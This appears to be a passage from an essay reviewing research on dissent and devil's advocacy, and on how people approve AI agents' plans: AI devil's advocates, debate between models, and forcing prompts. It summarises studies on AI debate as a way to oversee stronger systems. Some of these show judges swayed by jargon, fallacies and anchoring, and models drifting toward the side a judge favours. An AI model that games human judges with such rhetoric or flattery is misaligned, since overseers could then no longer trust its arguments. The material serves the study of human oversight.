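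A bigger limitation is that nearly all the students who lacked full information started with a wrong preference, so anything that unsettled those preferences had a good chance of helping. The experiment doesn't show how a wrong dissenter would affect a group that started with the right answer. In that respect, it resembles a test of approvers that includes only unsound plans. It also didn't include a devil's advocate.

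De Dreu and Weingart report that the benefit of disagreeing before a discussion disappears quickly as the conflict intensifies. A receptionist and a manager who are already angry with each other may therefore learn less from arguing about the booking system than two colleagues who get on.

### What makes dissent work

Dissenters may help by adding information, by making it easier for others to speak, or by showing enough conviction that others take the objection seriously. Dissent might also do harm if hearing the other side reassures people.

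Participants in Nemeth's experiments read the same arguments from sincere dissenters and devil's advocates, so new information can't explain why the sincere dissenters did better. In the pilot experiment, the dissenters knew no more than anyone else. But members of groups that disagreed later recalled a total of 9.5 facts they had learned from one another, compared with 5.2 in groups that agreed. This seems to be because the groups that disagreed spent longer discussing facts that only one person had received.

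This matters for an approver who works alone. If the manager and the receptionist argue about the weekend move, the interpreter notes are likely to come up, but a manager who only reads an objection on a screen doesn't learn what the receptionist knows. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues warn that reading a contrary opinion on paper may not have the same effects as discussing one.

*Minority Influence Theory* (Nemeth, 2010) argues that dissenters free other people to say what they believe, even when the dissenters are wrong. In an interview with Schlitz, *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that the majority on a jury's first ballot predicts the verdict almost 90% of the time, and that the majority's power comes from being unanimous. One objection breaks the unanimity. But this can't fully explain the effect of dissent, because sincere dissent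 made a difference in the personal injury experiment even though all the other members' comments were scripted. The pilot experiment can't separate the effect of freedom to speak from the need for people who disagree to keep talking until they reach a unanimous decision.

The speaker's conviction is a better explanation for Nemeth's results, but the explanation needs some refining. Nemeth told Schlitz that sincere dissenters are effective because they believe something different. Yet in the second experiment, one of the devil's advocates also held the dissenting view, and participants knew this. The difference was that the sincere dissenter had volunteered the objection. Someone who objects without being asked risks annoying the group, whereas a devil's advocate is only following instructions. Participants may also have seen little point in arguing with someone who was playing a part and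 couldn't be persuaded to change sides.

Conviction can persuade people without making them think harder. In *No guts, no glory* (2006), dissenters who were harassed for their position were more persuasive on several measures than speakers in a comparison group where everyone argued for acquittal. But the study did not confirm that minority dissent leads to more careful thinking than majority arguments do. If listeners respond only to courage, a brave dissenter who is wrong will also persuade them.

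None of these experiments measured whether hearing the other side made people comfortable with a bad decision. The supporting thoughts in Nemeth's first experiment are consistent with that effect, but annoyance at a pointless exercise could also have produced them. Comparing approvals of sound and unsound plans, with and without an easily dismissed objection, would test for this effect directly.

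Nemeth does think one substitute comes close to sincere dissent. At Finchwood Capital, an investment firm, people who have decided to buy a stock must spend several days writing a pages-long memo on why the decision is wrong, then answer questions about it. Nemeth offers no evidence that this improves the firm's results. But the decision-makers write the memo themselves, so they have to search for objections, as in considering the opposite.

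### The promoter of the faith

Devil's advocacy began in the Catholic Church, which created the role of promoter of the faith in 1587 to examine everything negative about each candidate for sainthood. According to Nemeth's article in Spirituality & Health, a devil's advocate might argue that all of a candidate's supposed miracles were fraudulent, while "God's advocate" argued for sainthood.

The devil's advocate's role in canonization is hard to evaluate because it was only one part of a process that could take decades or centuries. If a candidate failed, the advocate's arguments might have been decisive, or the rest of the investigation might have led to the same result. The Church streamlined the whole process when it ended the traditional role in 1983, so comparing the years before and after would not isolate the advocate's effect.

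After the reform, the Church invited the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who had publicly called Mother Teresa a fraud, to argue against her sainthood. One of his criticisms was that she wanted to convert people to Catholicism. The Church listened, decided that the argument was irrelevant, and made her a saint in 2016.

Nemeth presents this as sincere dissent and suspects that it led to better scrutiny, but gives no evidence that it did. Hitchens believed what he said, but the Church had also asked him to say it. That puts him close to the devil's advocate in the second experiment who believed the dissenting view and still had no effect. His failure to stop the canonisation doesn't show that the hearing was a formality. A wish to convert people is hardly a fault by the Church's own standards, so even a careful panel would have had reason to set that objection aside.

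### Warnings before 7 October 2023

Israeli military intelligence has a devil's-advocate unit, Ipcha Mistabra, whose job is to question the army's assessments. In the weeks before Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, officials generally believed that Hamas was deterred and wanted to keep Gaza quiet. According to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, the unit's head argued that this assessment was wrong and that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the rival Palestinian Authority was showing signs of recovery.

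The officer made this case four times. Two notes, dated 21 and 26 September, went to decision-makers throughout the military and the political leadership. The officer also spoke at an annual strategic assessment session on 26 September and, the next day, at a weekly debate before the head of military intelligence.

This account comes from a letter the officer wrote in December, after the attack, when everyone involved had a reason to show they had seen it coming. But the dates and wide distribution of the notes are specific enough to check. The letter describes what the officer argued but not how the recipients responded. Any changes they made were not enough. An army investigation described in Ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* found that military intelligence and the army's Southern Command received at least five warning signs that night, which officials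 explained away.

The officer seems to have believed the argument, but readers would have expected a contrary note from that office whatever its head believed, because disagreeing was its job. That expectation may not explain why officials ignored the notes, since superiors also dismissed sincere warnings from outside the unit. A sergeant in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, emailed senior intelligence officers in late September or early October to warn them about Hamas's attack plan. According to IDA, a lieutenant colonel replied to the sergeant's warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me." Lawfare reports that surveillance soldiers on the Gaza border also raised concerns about suspicious activity and say that their superiors ignored them.

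The warnings could have supported one another. The devil's-advocate unit explained why Hamas might want a confrontation, while the sergeant and the border soldiers had evidence of its preparations. Either could seem far-fetched without the other. In the pilot experiment, too, groups could find the right answer only by combining facts that different people held.

General reminders to be careful don't seem to have helped either. Two weeks before the attack, the commander of Unit 8200 warned the unit in writing that the intelligence failure before the 1973 war could happen again and asked everyone to be more vigilant (NIPP, 2024). Like the instruction to be fair in Lord and colleagues' experiments, the message described an attitude to take without identifying which belief to question.

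This case can't show whether devil's advocacy works in intelligence. A unit whose job is to contradict will sometimes be right, so to judge its value we would also need to know how many of its warnings were false alarms. CTC Sentinel (2024) concludes that the failure probably came from several problems that had built up among politicians and intelligence officials. Even an excellent devil's advocate could have fixed only some of them.

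### George Ball and the Vietnam War

The best-known account of how dissent can comfort the people who hear it comes from James Thomson, an East Asia specialist who worked at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, Thomson (1968) calls the treatment of officials who doubted the war the "domestication of dissenters". The doubters wanted to keep their place in the government and their colleagues wanted a clear conscience, so the colleagues made them welcome and continued the policy.

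Thomson's main example is George Ball, the under secretary of state. Once Ball began to express doubts, colleagues encouraged him to become the "inhouse devil's advocate" on Vietnam. They asked him to make his case from time to time, but the war kept growing. Thomson assumes that Ball felt good because he had fought for what was right. The others felt good because "they had given a full hearing to the dovish option."

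Ball's dissent was sincere. In *George Ball -- Interview I*, recorded for the Johnson presidential library, Ball (1971) recalled believing as early as 1963 that the United States should get out of Vietnam, and finding no sympathy for that view. He especially worried that each increase in troops would make it harder to leave, which is how escalation of commitment traps people. Ball was recalling his own views after the war had become unpopular, but his recollection fits Thomson's account.

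Ball also proposed an alternative. Ball (1971) explains in *George Ball -- Interview II* that he had outlined a political settlement and spent two weeks with Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, turning it into specific steps for the South Vietnamese government. His colleagues therefore had a sincere dissenter with a long-standing argument and a detailed counter-plan, but by treating him as the official devil's advocate, they could listen to all of it as part of the routine.

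Thomson was an insider who had come to oppose the war, and he could not test whether hearing Ball out made officials more willing to escalate. He concedes that matters might have got worse faster if Ball had kept quiet or left earlier. Officials may have listened in good faith and disagreed. The case does show that a sincere dissenter can end up in an assigned role without changing his mind, and that people can then think they have answered his objections when they have only heard them.

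The government also used dissent to reassure people outside it. Thomson writes that officials with doubts spent much of their time answering critics of the war, because their own doubts made them good at it. In September 1965 he had to prepare a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and he fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title.

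## Objections supplied by a language model

The clinic's manager could also ask a second language model that had no part in writing the plan to argue against the weekend move. This would take seconds, and the model has no career or working relationships to protect. But much like the bookkeeper, it would be objecting because it was asked to, and it knows less about the clinic.

### Early experiments

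Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommender*, tested an AI devil's advocate on people who decided alone, as most approvers do. Their 140 participants sorted 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. They chose a category, saw the AI's help and could then change their answer. Each participant had one of three kinds of help:

- A recommender named a category and highlighted words for and against it.
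- An analyser showed the evidence for and against every category but recommended none.
- A devil's advocate highlighted only the words that counted against the participant's choice and suggested another category, even when the AI agreed with the participant.

People got about 80% of the items right unaided. When the AI was 90% accurate, those with the recommender did best. When it was 65% accurate, those with the analyser did best, but they reliably outperformed only those with the devil's advocate. Ma and colleagues conclude that the devil's advocate reduced overreliance (accepting wrong AI output) but led people to reject more of the AI's correct advice. This looks more like general caution than an improved ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice. Participants were also reluctant to keep using the devil's advocate, however accurate the AI was.

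The advocate in that experiment attacked the participant's own answer, whereas a manager wants someone to attack the agent's plan. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compares the two targets. The researchers had 120 small groups discuss an AI's recommendation and predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. They had trained this AI on a skewed sample, so it did badly on Black defendants with few earlier crimes. In some groups, GPT-3.5 argued against the majority's first opinion, and in others it argued against the AI's recommendation. GPT-3.5 either posted three short criticisms at the start or kept responding throughout.

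Of the four kinds of advocate tested, only the one that attacked the recommendation and kept responding made groups more accurate than groups with no advocate. This result was only just significant (*p* = 0.047) and would not remain so after correcting for the four comparisons. None of the four reliably reduced how often groups followed a wrong recommendation. The gain in accuracy came mainly from defendants of the kind the AI had been trained on, for whom the AI's recommendations were least likely to mislead anyone.

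One reason, Chiang and colleagues suggest, is that their advocate received the AI's recommendation but no information about the AI's training data, so it had little basis for explaining why the AI might be wrong about a particular defendant. A model that reads only the clinic's plan has the same problem, because the plan doesn't mention the interpreter notes.

### Summaries, nudges and dissent together

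Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, found a much larger improvement with a newer model. In an online chat, 138 groups of three strangers each chose among three candidates for a professorship. The best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, with four to the others' three each. Each member saw only some of the ratings, which made a different candidate look best to each of them.

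In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the chat. It could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member to contribute, or play devil's advocate by making the case for a rival candidate when the group agreed quickly. After each new message, it scored how helpful each of these interventions would be and sent the highest-scoring one if it scored above 70 out of 100. Its only information about the ratings came from members' messages. Its interventions appeared in the shared chat in some groups and went to each member privately in others.

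| | No AI | Private messages | Shared messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that chose the best candidate | 15 of 46 (32.6%) | 26 of 46 (56.5%) | 26 of 46 (56.5%) |
| Members who saw a summary | – | 98% | 100% |
| Members who saw a nudge | – | 22% | 59% |
| Members who saw a devil's advocate message | – | 56% | 76% |

Because every group with the AI could receive all three kinds of message, nobody knows how much the dissent contributed. The summaries could account for most of the gain. They listed how many exceptional ratings had come up for each candidate, the count that determined the right answer, and almost everyone saw a summary. Accuracy was also the same whether messages were private or shared, even though devil's advocate messages reached fewer people when private. That is a small reason to doubt that dissent produced most of the gain, but the two versions also differed in other ways.

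The scoring also makes the improvement harder to interpret, because a group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate. Groups with the AI were more likely to vote unanimously for someone, and these groups also sent nearly 60% more messages agreeing with a choice. Part of the improvement may come from a hesitant third member joining two who were already right. A devil's advocate is supposed to disrupt agreement, so the increase in agreement also suggests that the other messages mattered.

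The groups also had the missing facts among them. With shared messages, they mentioned an average of 2.3 facts about the best candidate that only one member had received, compared with 1.7 without the AI. If the clinic's receptionist were in the chat, a nudge might bring out the interpreter notes, but a manager who discusses the plan alone with the model has no colleague there to supply them.

### When the dissenter has less power

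Junior members of a group may hesitate to contradict senior ones. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied whether it would help if an AI objected first. They put 48 people into 12 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior", and told everyone that the seniors would decide whether the junior received a bonus. The instructions steered seniors towards a safe option and juniors towards a bold one. Each group made one decision without AI and another with GPT-4o, which posted a counterargument after about every eight messages.

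On seven-point scales, average satisfaction with the process rose from 5.10 to 5.55 and satisfaction with the outcome from 5.31 to 5.89. Psychological safety, the feeling that one can disagree without being punished for it, rose from 5.38 to 5.65 and mental workload from 3.93 to 4.12, but neither of these changes was statistically significant.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues extended the design to 96 people in 24 groups in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026). Junior members' psychological safety scores when AI supplied counterarguments had exactly the same average and spread as in the 2025 study, so the later study probably includes the earlier groups and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

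The new feature was a relay, which let juniors in half of the groups send objections privately to the AI. The AI reworded them and posted them as its own, without the seniors knowing. The relay made juniors feel worse, although Lee and colleagues had expected it to protect them. Juniors' psychological safety averaged 3.17 with the relay and 4.25 without any AI. Their satisfaction with the outcome averaged 3.25 with the relay and 5.08 when the AI posted only its own counterarguments. They also found the relay more mentally demanding, partly because they had to follow the discussion while working out what to tell the AI.

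Some juniors had watched the group ignore their own argument after the AI posted it. One senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." The seniors had no sign that anyone believed the objection, although the junior did. If the receptionist can safely object to the weekend move, the manager should probably see the objection under the receptionist's name.

Across all conditions, about 80% of the final decisions matched the seniors' preference, and Lee and colleagues describe the decisions as largely unchanged by the counterarguments. Neither option was correct, so the study can't show whether the juniors should have won more often. But people were more satisfied with decisions that mostly went the same way as before, which is compatible with Thomson's view that officials took comfort from hearing George Ball.

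Chiang and colleagues found nearly the reverse. The groups whose advocate kept attacking the AI's recommendation were the most accurate, but their members rated their own performance lowest. Members of groups with no advocate also thought their teammates' information was more useful than these members did. An office that chose its AI dissenter by staff preference could easily pass over the one that would most improve its accuracy.

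### Two models and a human judge

A second model could also argue for a different answer, with a person judging between the two. AI researchers call this "debate" and proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. They usually compare it with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. In both experiments below, the single model had to defend the wrong answer about half the time.

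In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge whether specific claims about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used little-known scientific and technological developments as topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each of their judges saw only one debate or consultation, and about half began with a false belief about the general topic.

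| Experiment | Models arguing | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Two, on opposite sides | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | One | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Two, on opposite sides | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | One | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Rahman and colleagues' results allow an estimate of counterfactual sensitivity, if siding with a model counts as approval. With one model, people sided with it in 84% of the sessions where it was right and 63% of those where it was wrong, a difference of 21 points. With two opposing models, they sided with the right one 70% of the time and the wrong one 30%, a difference of 40 points, so opposition roughly doubled their ability to tell a right position from a wrong one.

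Much of the benefit of debate came from helping judges who were already right keep their answers. Among people with mainstream views, judges abandoned a correct answer in 23% of sessions with one model, compared with 9% of debates. Debate beat the single model by 15 points in this group. Among sceptics the advantage was about 5 points, too small to rule out chance.

Carro and colleagues' result is less clear than it looks. The judges who saw a debate improved reliably, but they had started unusually low, so some improvement was likely anyway. The percentages imply that 53 of 92 judges were right after a debate and 39 of 80 after hearing one model, a gap that chance could easily produce. Two other sets of judges read debates before discussing them with others. Their accuracy rose from 52% to 63% and from 50% to 54%, but neither rise was reliable after correction for multiple tests. The discussion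 added almost nothing.

One explanation for the advantage of debate is that a single advocate can leave out evidence against its position. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in an earlier experiment with human judges, many errors arose because the lone consultant obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent has a reason to bring up that evidence if it has access to it. In the earlier work that Carro and colleagues review, debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, while short debates without full access to the information did not improve judges' accuracy. The clinic's agent has read the old database and the manager hasn't, so a second model would be much more useful if it could inspect both booking systems as well as the plan.

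*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) objects that forcing a lone model to defend an answer it would not otherwise endorse can make consultancy look artificially bad compared with debate. An agent that proposes a plan has chosen it, and is presumably right more than half the time. At the rates Rahman and colleagues observed, people with a single adviser would match the accuracy of debate once the adviser was right in about 70% of cases. Many agents probably exceed that on routine work. But the same people would reject only 37% of the wrong positions, compared with 70% after a debate. Debate therefore makes most sense for steps that are hard to undo, such as deleting the old copy.

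Judges can also be swayed by rhetoric when they hear opposing arguments. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and pick the culprit. One model accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to be longer, use more jargon, contain logical fallacies or exploit anchoring. These changes moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the rewritten side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not it was right. Only 30% of participants could say afterwards which side had used these tactics.

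In Liu and colleagues' study, judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to speaking order, but the same side always spoke first within each of the four stories, so two of the stories may just have been harder. Overall accuracy averaged a little over 50%, about what guessing would achieve. The study had no comparison group that heard only one model, so it can't show whether the debates helped.

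Participants who explained their verdict by pointing to physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Better judges may look for such evidence, or the evidence may have helped them. For the clinic, the equivalent would be a list of the fields in both systems, which the manager can check without deciding which model argues better.

### Whether a model's dissent can be sincere

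Chiang and colleagues hoped that a language model could offer "genuine opposing viewpoints" without putting any member of the group at risk, but the model they used as devil's advocate always opposed the recommendation or the majority view, whatever that was. Another option is to ask a separate model whether the plan is sound and show the manager that model's objections only if it rates the plan as bad.

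A reviewing model's rating would be informative even if the manager never read the reasons. Suppose that 10 of every 100 plans are unsound, and that the model gives a bad rating to 6 of those 10 and to 9 of the 90 sound ones. A plan with a bad rating then has a 40% chance of being unsound, four times the usual risk. A model told to attack the plans would object to all 100, so an objection alone would leave the risk at 10%, and the manager would have to judge the arguments. However, the 4 unsound plans that the reviewing model passes may get less attention than they would have without it.

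This advantage doesn't depend on whether a model has beliefs the way people do. To dissent sincerely in a fuller sense, it would at least need a stable position of its own. To look for such positions, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, asked four models about 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions. They asked each question five times, then reworded it, and kept the 145 on which every model stayed consistent.

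The models then debated these questions with another AI model as judge. They won more often when they defended their own position, much as sincere dissenters have an advantage among people. But when a second AI judge compared the arguments side by side, it rated those against a model's own position as better, especially for clarity and relevance. A model told to argue against its own position may therefore write objections that look better than sincere ones. Human judges might react differently to both kinds of argument.

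The models also tended to choose the judge's side when they could pick a side and knew that the judge was inclined to disagree with them. Their task was to persuade that judge, which is not a reviewer's task, but the result is a good reason not to tell a reviewing model that the manager likes the plan.

Research on perceived conviction predicts that the instructed attacker's objections should prompt as little new thinking as those of Nemeth's devil's advocates, because the manager knows that it would have attacked any plan. The prediction for the reviewing model, which is asked for a judgment but not for a particular answer, depends on why dissent in Nemeth's second experiment helped only when the dissenter had volunteered it. If it helped because the dissenter was free to agree, the reviewing model's objections should carry more weight than the attacker's, as long as the manager knows that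 the reviewing model passes most plans. If it helped because the dissenter took a risk by speaking up, the reviewing model should do no better than the attacker, because nothing happens to a model that objects.

The seniors who ignored the AI in the 2026 study by Lee and colleagues seem to support the second possibility. However, that AI posted a counterargument every eight messages regardless of what the group had said, so the seniors may have ignored it more because its objections were routine than because it was a machine. An experiment with sound and unsound plans could separate these explanations by giving approvers the same objection but varying its stated source. Some would hear that it came from a model instructed to attack the plan, others that it came from a model that had reviewed the plan and rated it bad, and others that it came from a colleague.

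## Prompts that make people question an AI plan

An approval screen can also leave the manager to find the objections. For instance, before the approve button works, the manager might have to choose one step of the weekend move and write down the assumptions behind it. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a step in an interface that makes the user think before continuing. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors interrupt their own quick judgments with checklists, pauses before a diagnosis and rules about excluding an alternative.

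### Slowing people down

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied cognitive forcing functions to AI-assisted decisions. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons, but it picked out the wrong ingredient for a quarter of the meals. The suggestion appeared immediately in two ordinary designs. In three forcing designs, people had to click to see it, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds.

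The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

These averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw the suggestion at once and 67% with the forcing designs. If agreeing with the AI counts as approval, counterfactual sensitivity rose from about 8 points to 19. The forcing designs seem to have made people better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, as well as more cautious. Overall accuracy barely changed because a small loss on the many correct suggestions nearly cancelled a larger gain on the few wrong ones. When the AI was wrong, people with a forcing design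 still did much worse than people with no AI.

People found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse with it when the AI was wrong. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than others. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy on the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, rose from 2% to 11%. Accuracy for the others rose from 3% to 6%, a change too small to be reliable.

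All three forcing designs give people time to think or have them make their own guess first, but none tells them what to check. That may be enough for judging a photograph of dinner, since most people can recognize potatoes. But the clinic's manager can't draft a database migration before reading the agent's, and waiting 30 seconds would not make the manager think of the interpreter notes.

### Questions about the plan itself

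Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing functions on AI plans, in the closest experiment so far to plan approval. They say that the 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues made people consider why a suggestion might be wrong, but none of that study's three designs did this. The prompts that Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues used come closer to considering the opposite.

The 214 participants worked through five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or summarising council minutes. For each task they read a plan and a draft based on it, both written by the language model GPT-4o, and rated how ready these were to use. Each participant then saw one of four screens:

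- **Assumptions (45 people):** they chose at least one step and identified the assumptions behind it, either from a list or in their own words.
- **What-if (50 people):** they chose the most critical step and described what would happen if it failed or changed.
- **Both (59 people):** they answered the assumptions questions and then the what-if questions.
- **No prompt (60 people):** they clicked "Proceed".

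The what-if questions resemble a pre-mortem, except that people reason forward from a failure to its effects instead of explaining what caused it.

Participants then rated the plan and draft again and wrote feedback. Ghosh and colleagues had planted errors in three of the five plans, and the drafts based on those plans repeated the errors. The researchers counted participants who accepted flawed work in their feedback as overreliant on that task, and those who rejected sound work as underreliant.

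Overreliance was lowest with the assumptions prompt and highest with the what-if prompt (chi-squared = 10.25, corrected *p* = 0.008). The reported statistics imply a gap of roughly 15 to 20 percentage points. Neither prompt differed significantly from having no prompt, so the result doesn't show that either is better than a "Proceed" button. Underreliance was also lowest with the assumptions prompt, but these differences could easily be due to chance. If real, they would suggest that the prompt helped people tell good plans from bad ones instead of making them more cautious in general.

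The *p*-value makes the main result look firmer than it is, because the test treated 285 judgments as independent when each of the 95 people involved made three. Ghosh and colleagues assigned participants to groups in rotation, but 60 finished without a prompt and only 45 with the assumptions prompt, so the groups lost different numbers of people. If the less patient participants had left, those who stayed would have done better regardless of the prompt. However, 59 people finished in the group that saw both prompts, so the assumptions questions probably didn't drive people away.

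Participants' ratings give little support to Ghosh and colleagues' conclusion that users found the less effective what-if prompt more helpful than the assumptions prompt. Helpfulness ratings did not differ reliably between the groups that saw only one prompt, though the group that saw both gave higher ratings than either. In separate interviews with 12 people who tried each prompt, six liked the assumptions prompt best and four preferred the what-if prompt. The ratings better support the idea that people value having more questions, since the group with both prompts was no more accurate than the group with only the assumptions prompt.

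### A contradiction in the results

Ghosh and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that accounted for repeated judgments, differences between tasks, and participants' traits. They write that its results match the raw results, but the accuracy figures they give are in the reverse order.

| Prompt | Rank on raw accuracy | Adjusted accuracy as printed | Adjusted accuracy if the coding was reversed |
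|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 1 | 33% | 67% |
| Both | 2 | 42% | 58% |
| None | 3 | 52% | 48% |
| What-if | 4 | 58% | 42% |

In the statistical model as printed, the odds of accurate feedback were 0.45 times as high with the assumptions prompt as with no prompt. The appendix defines a score of 1 as a correct judgment, so the prompt that looked best in the raw data appears to have reduced accuracy. Yet the appendix also describes this result as fewer incorrect judgments.

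The most likely explanation is that someone reversed the coding, so that the model predicted mistakes instead of correct answers. Subtracting each printed figure from 100%, as in the last column, restores the raw order. A reversal would also explain why the printed model shows higher accuracy on the flawed plans, when participants' raw accuracy was lower on them. The paper doesn't confirm a reversal, though, and a reversal wouldn't explain every discrepancy. The appendix gives both *p* = 0.002 and *p* = 0.33 for the comparison between the assumptions prompt and no prompt, a bigger difference than a correction for multiple comparisons would normally produce.

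The adjusted model is evidence against the prompt that asks about assumptions, unless the coding was reversed, in which case it might be the study's best evidence that the prompt helps. Someone with the data could check the coding quickly, but until that happens the experiment is a weak basis for choosing an approval screen.

### Help hidden in the answer options

Even a corrected analysis couldn't show that thinking about assumptions is better than thinking about failures, because the two groups received different amounts of help. GPT-4o wrote a pair of possible answers for each step in the assumptions prompt. The what-if prompt used the same template for every task, with a blank box for the consequences.

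For all three flawed plans, some of the answer options came close to naming the error:

- The plan for the product reviews emphasised praise, although many reviews were complaints. One option for that step raised the idea of a balanced view of positives and negatives.
- The plan for the council minutes left out follow-up actions, although the task called for them. One option for the last step was that "Action-items are not the focus of executive awareness."
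- The plan for a news summary added material about Anne Frank's resilience and legacy, although the museum executives who would read it needed only the new findings. One option was that this audience required such material.

Participants only had to open one step, so some would have missed these hints. But on average they opened several, and anyone who read the option about action items had good reason to look for them in the plan. The assumptions prompt may have worked partly as devil's advocacy, by supplying objections in the form of a quiz.

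The what-if prompt was also a poor fit for the planted errors. People who imagine a step failing assume that the step is worth doing, but none of the three errors was a useful step whose failure would have damaged later ones. If the instruction to emphasise praise had failed, the report on the product reviews would have been better. The missing step in the minutes wasn't on the list, so nobody could choose it.

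The clinic's plan does have such a step. A manager who asks what happens if Saturday's conversion goes wrong may notice that Monday's deletion removes the only way to undo it. The what-if prompt might therefore work better on plans whose actions depend on one another than it did on plans for writing, where the user can throw away a bad draft. Participants in the experiment could also find errors by reading the finished draft, while the manager has only the plan to check.

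Researchers could separate the effect of the question type from the effect of the help by giving both prompts model-written options or leaving both blank. The model that writes the options should not be told which plans contain an error. Ghosh and colleagues told GPT-4o what kind of error to put into each flawed plan, but they don't report whether it had that information when it wrote the options.

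The interviews suggest one benefit that doesn't depend on hints. Without a prompt, five of the 12 people started with the draft and three used the plan only for reference. Both prompts led people to return to steps they had skipped, and often to the source material. One person who had skimmed the draft without knowing what to check returned to a step and realised that it relied on information the source didn't contain.

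### Evidence without a recommendation

With all these prompts, the user still starts from the AI's answer. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes removing that starting point. In Miller's "evaluative AI", the user decides which options to examine, and the system gives evidence for and against each one without necessarily recommending any.

Miller compares two imaginary friends. Bluster always announces an answer and defends it, while Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you reasons for and against it. Miller argues that an AI with a forcing function that delays its recommendation is still acting like Bluster. In Miller's example of evaluative AI, a system for diagnosing skin lesions narrows seven possible conditions to three. A doctor who selects one of the three sees which features of the lesion support or count against it.

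Miller intends this for infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes, and acknowledges that people may ignore evidence just as they ignore explanations. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) suggests using formal models of argument to build such systems, but reports no experiment.

The first tests gave conflicting results. In *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024), people judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. Those who saw evidence about all three prices made better judgments and relied less on wrong AI predictions than those who saw a recommendation with the evidence for it, but they also rejected slightly more correct predictions. The study had no group that made the judgments without AI.

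In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024), 375 people estimated the chance that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. Their score was the average squared gap between the estimate and the truth, so lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.25. People who could open evidence for and against averaged 0.230, compared with 0.200 for people with no AI and 0.173 for people who saw only a recommendation. The differences between the five groups were not statistically reliable. Only 63% of the people who had to click for the evidence opened both sides every time. The AI scored 0.178, not much better than people without it, so it could do little to improve their estimates in any format.

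A newer experiment bears more directly on plans that list alternatives. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a theme was present, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The form of help made no reliable difference to accuracy or to d-prime, a measure of how well people tell two things apart. But recommendations changed how much evidence people needed before they said a theme was present.

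| Help from the AI | Change in evidence threshold compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with alternatives to explore | −0.21 |
| Evidence to explore, no recommendation | −0.09 (not reliable) |

Letting people explore alternatives did not undo the effect of a recommendation. A plan proposal with a list of rejected options also pairs a recommendation with alternatives, so the list alone may not restore the manager's own standard of evidence. Benk and Miller's description of the shift as a hidden bias may be too strong, because people with no AI were already reluctant to say that a theme was present, and a lower threshold could have brought judgments closer to neutral. People who explored evidence without a recommendation took the longest, averaging 48.5 seconds, compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation.

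In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Participants could open the documents behind each verdict with one click. They named these documents as the most useful information whether or not the AI was right, but opened them less when the AI also gave a written explanation. If approvers behave similarly, a fluent paragraph about why the weekend move is safe could keep the manager from opening the list of fields.

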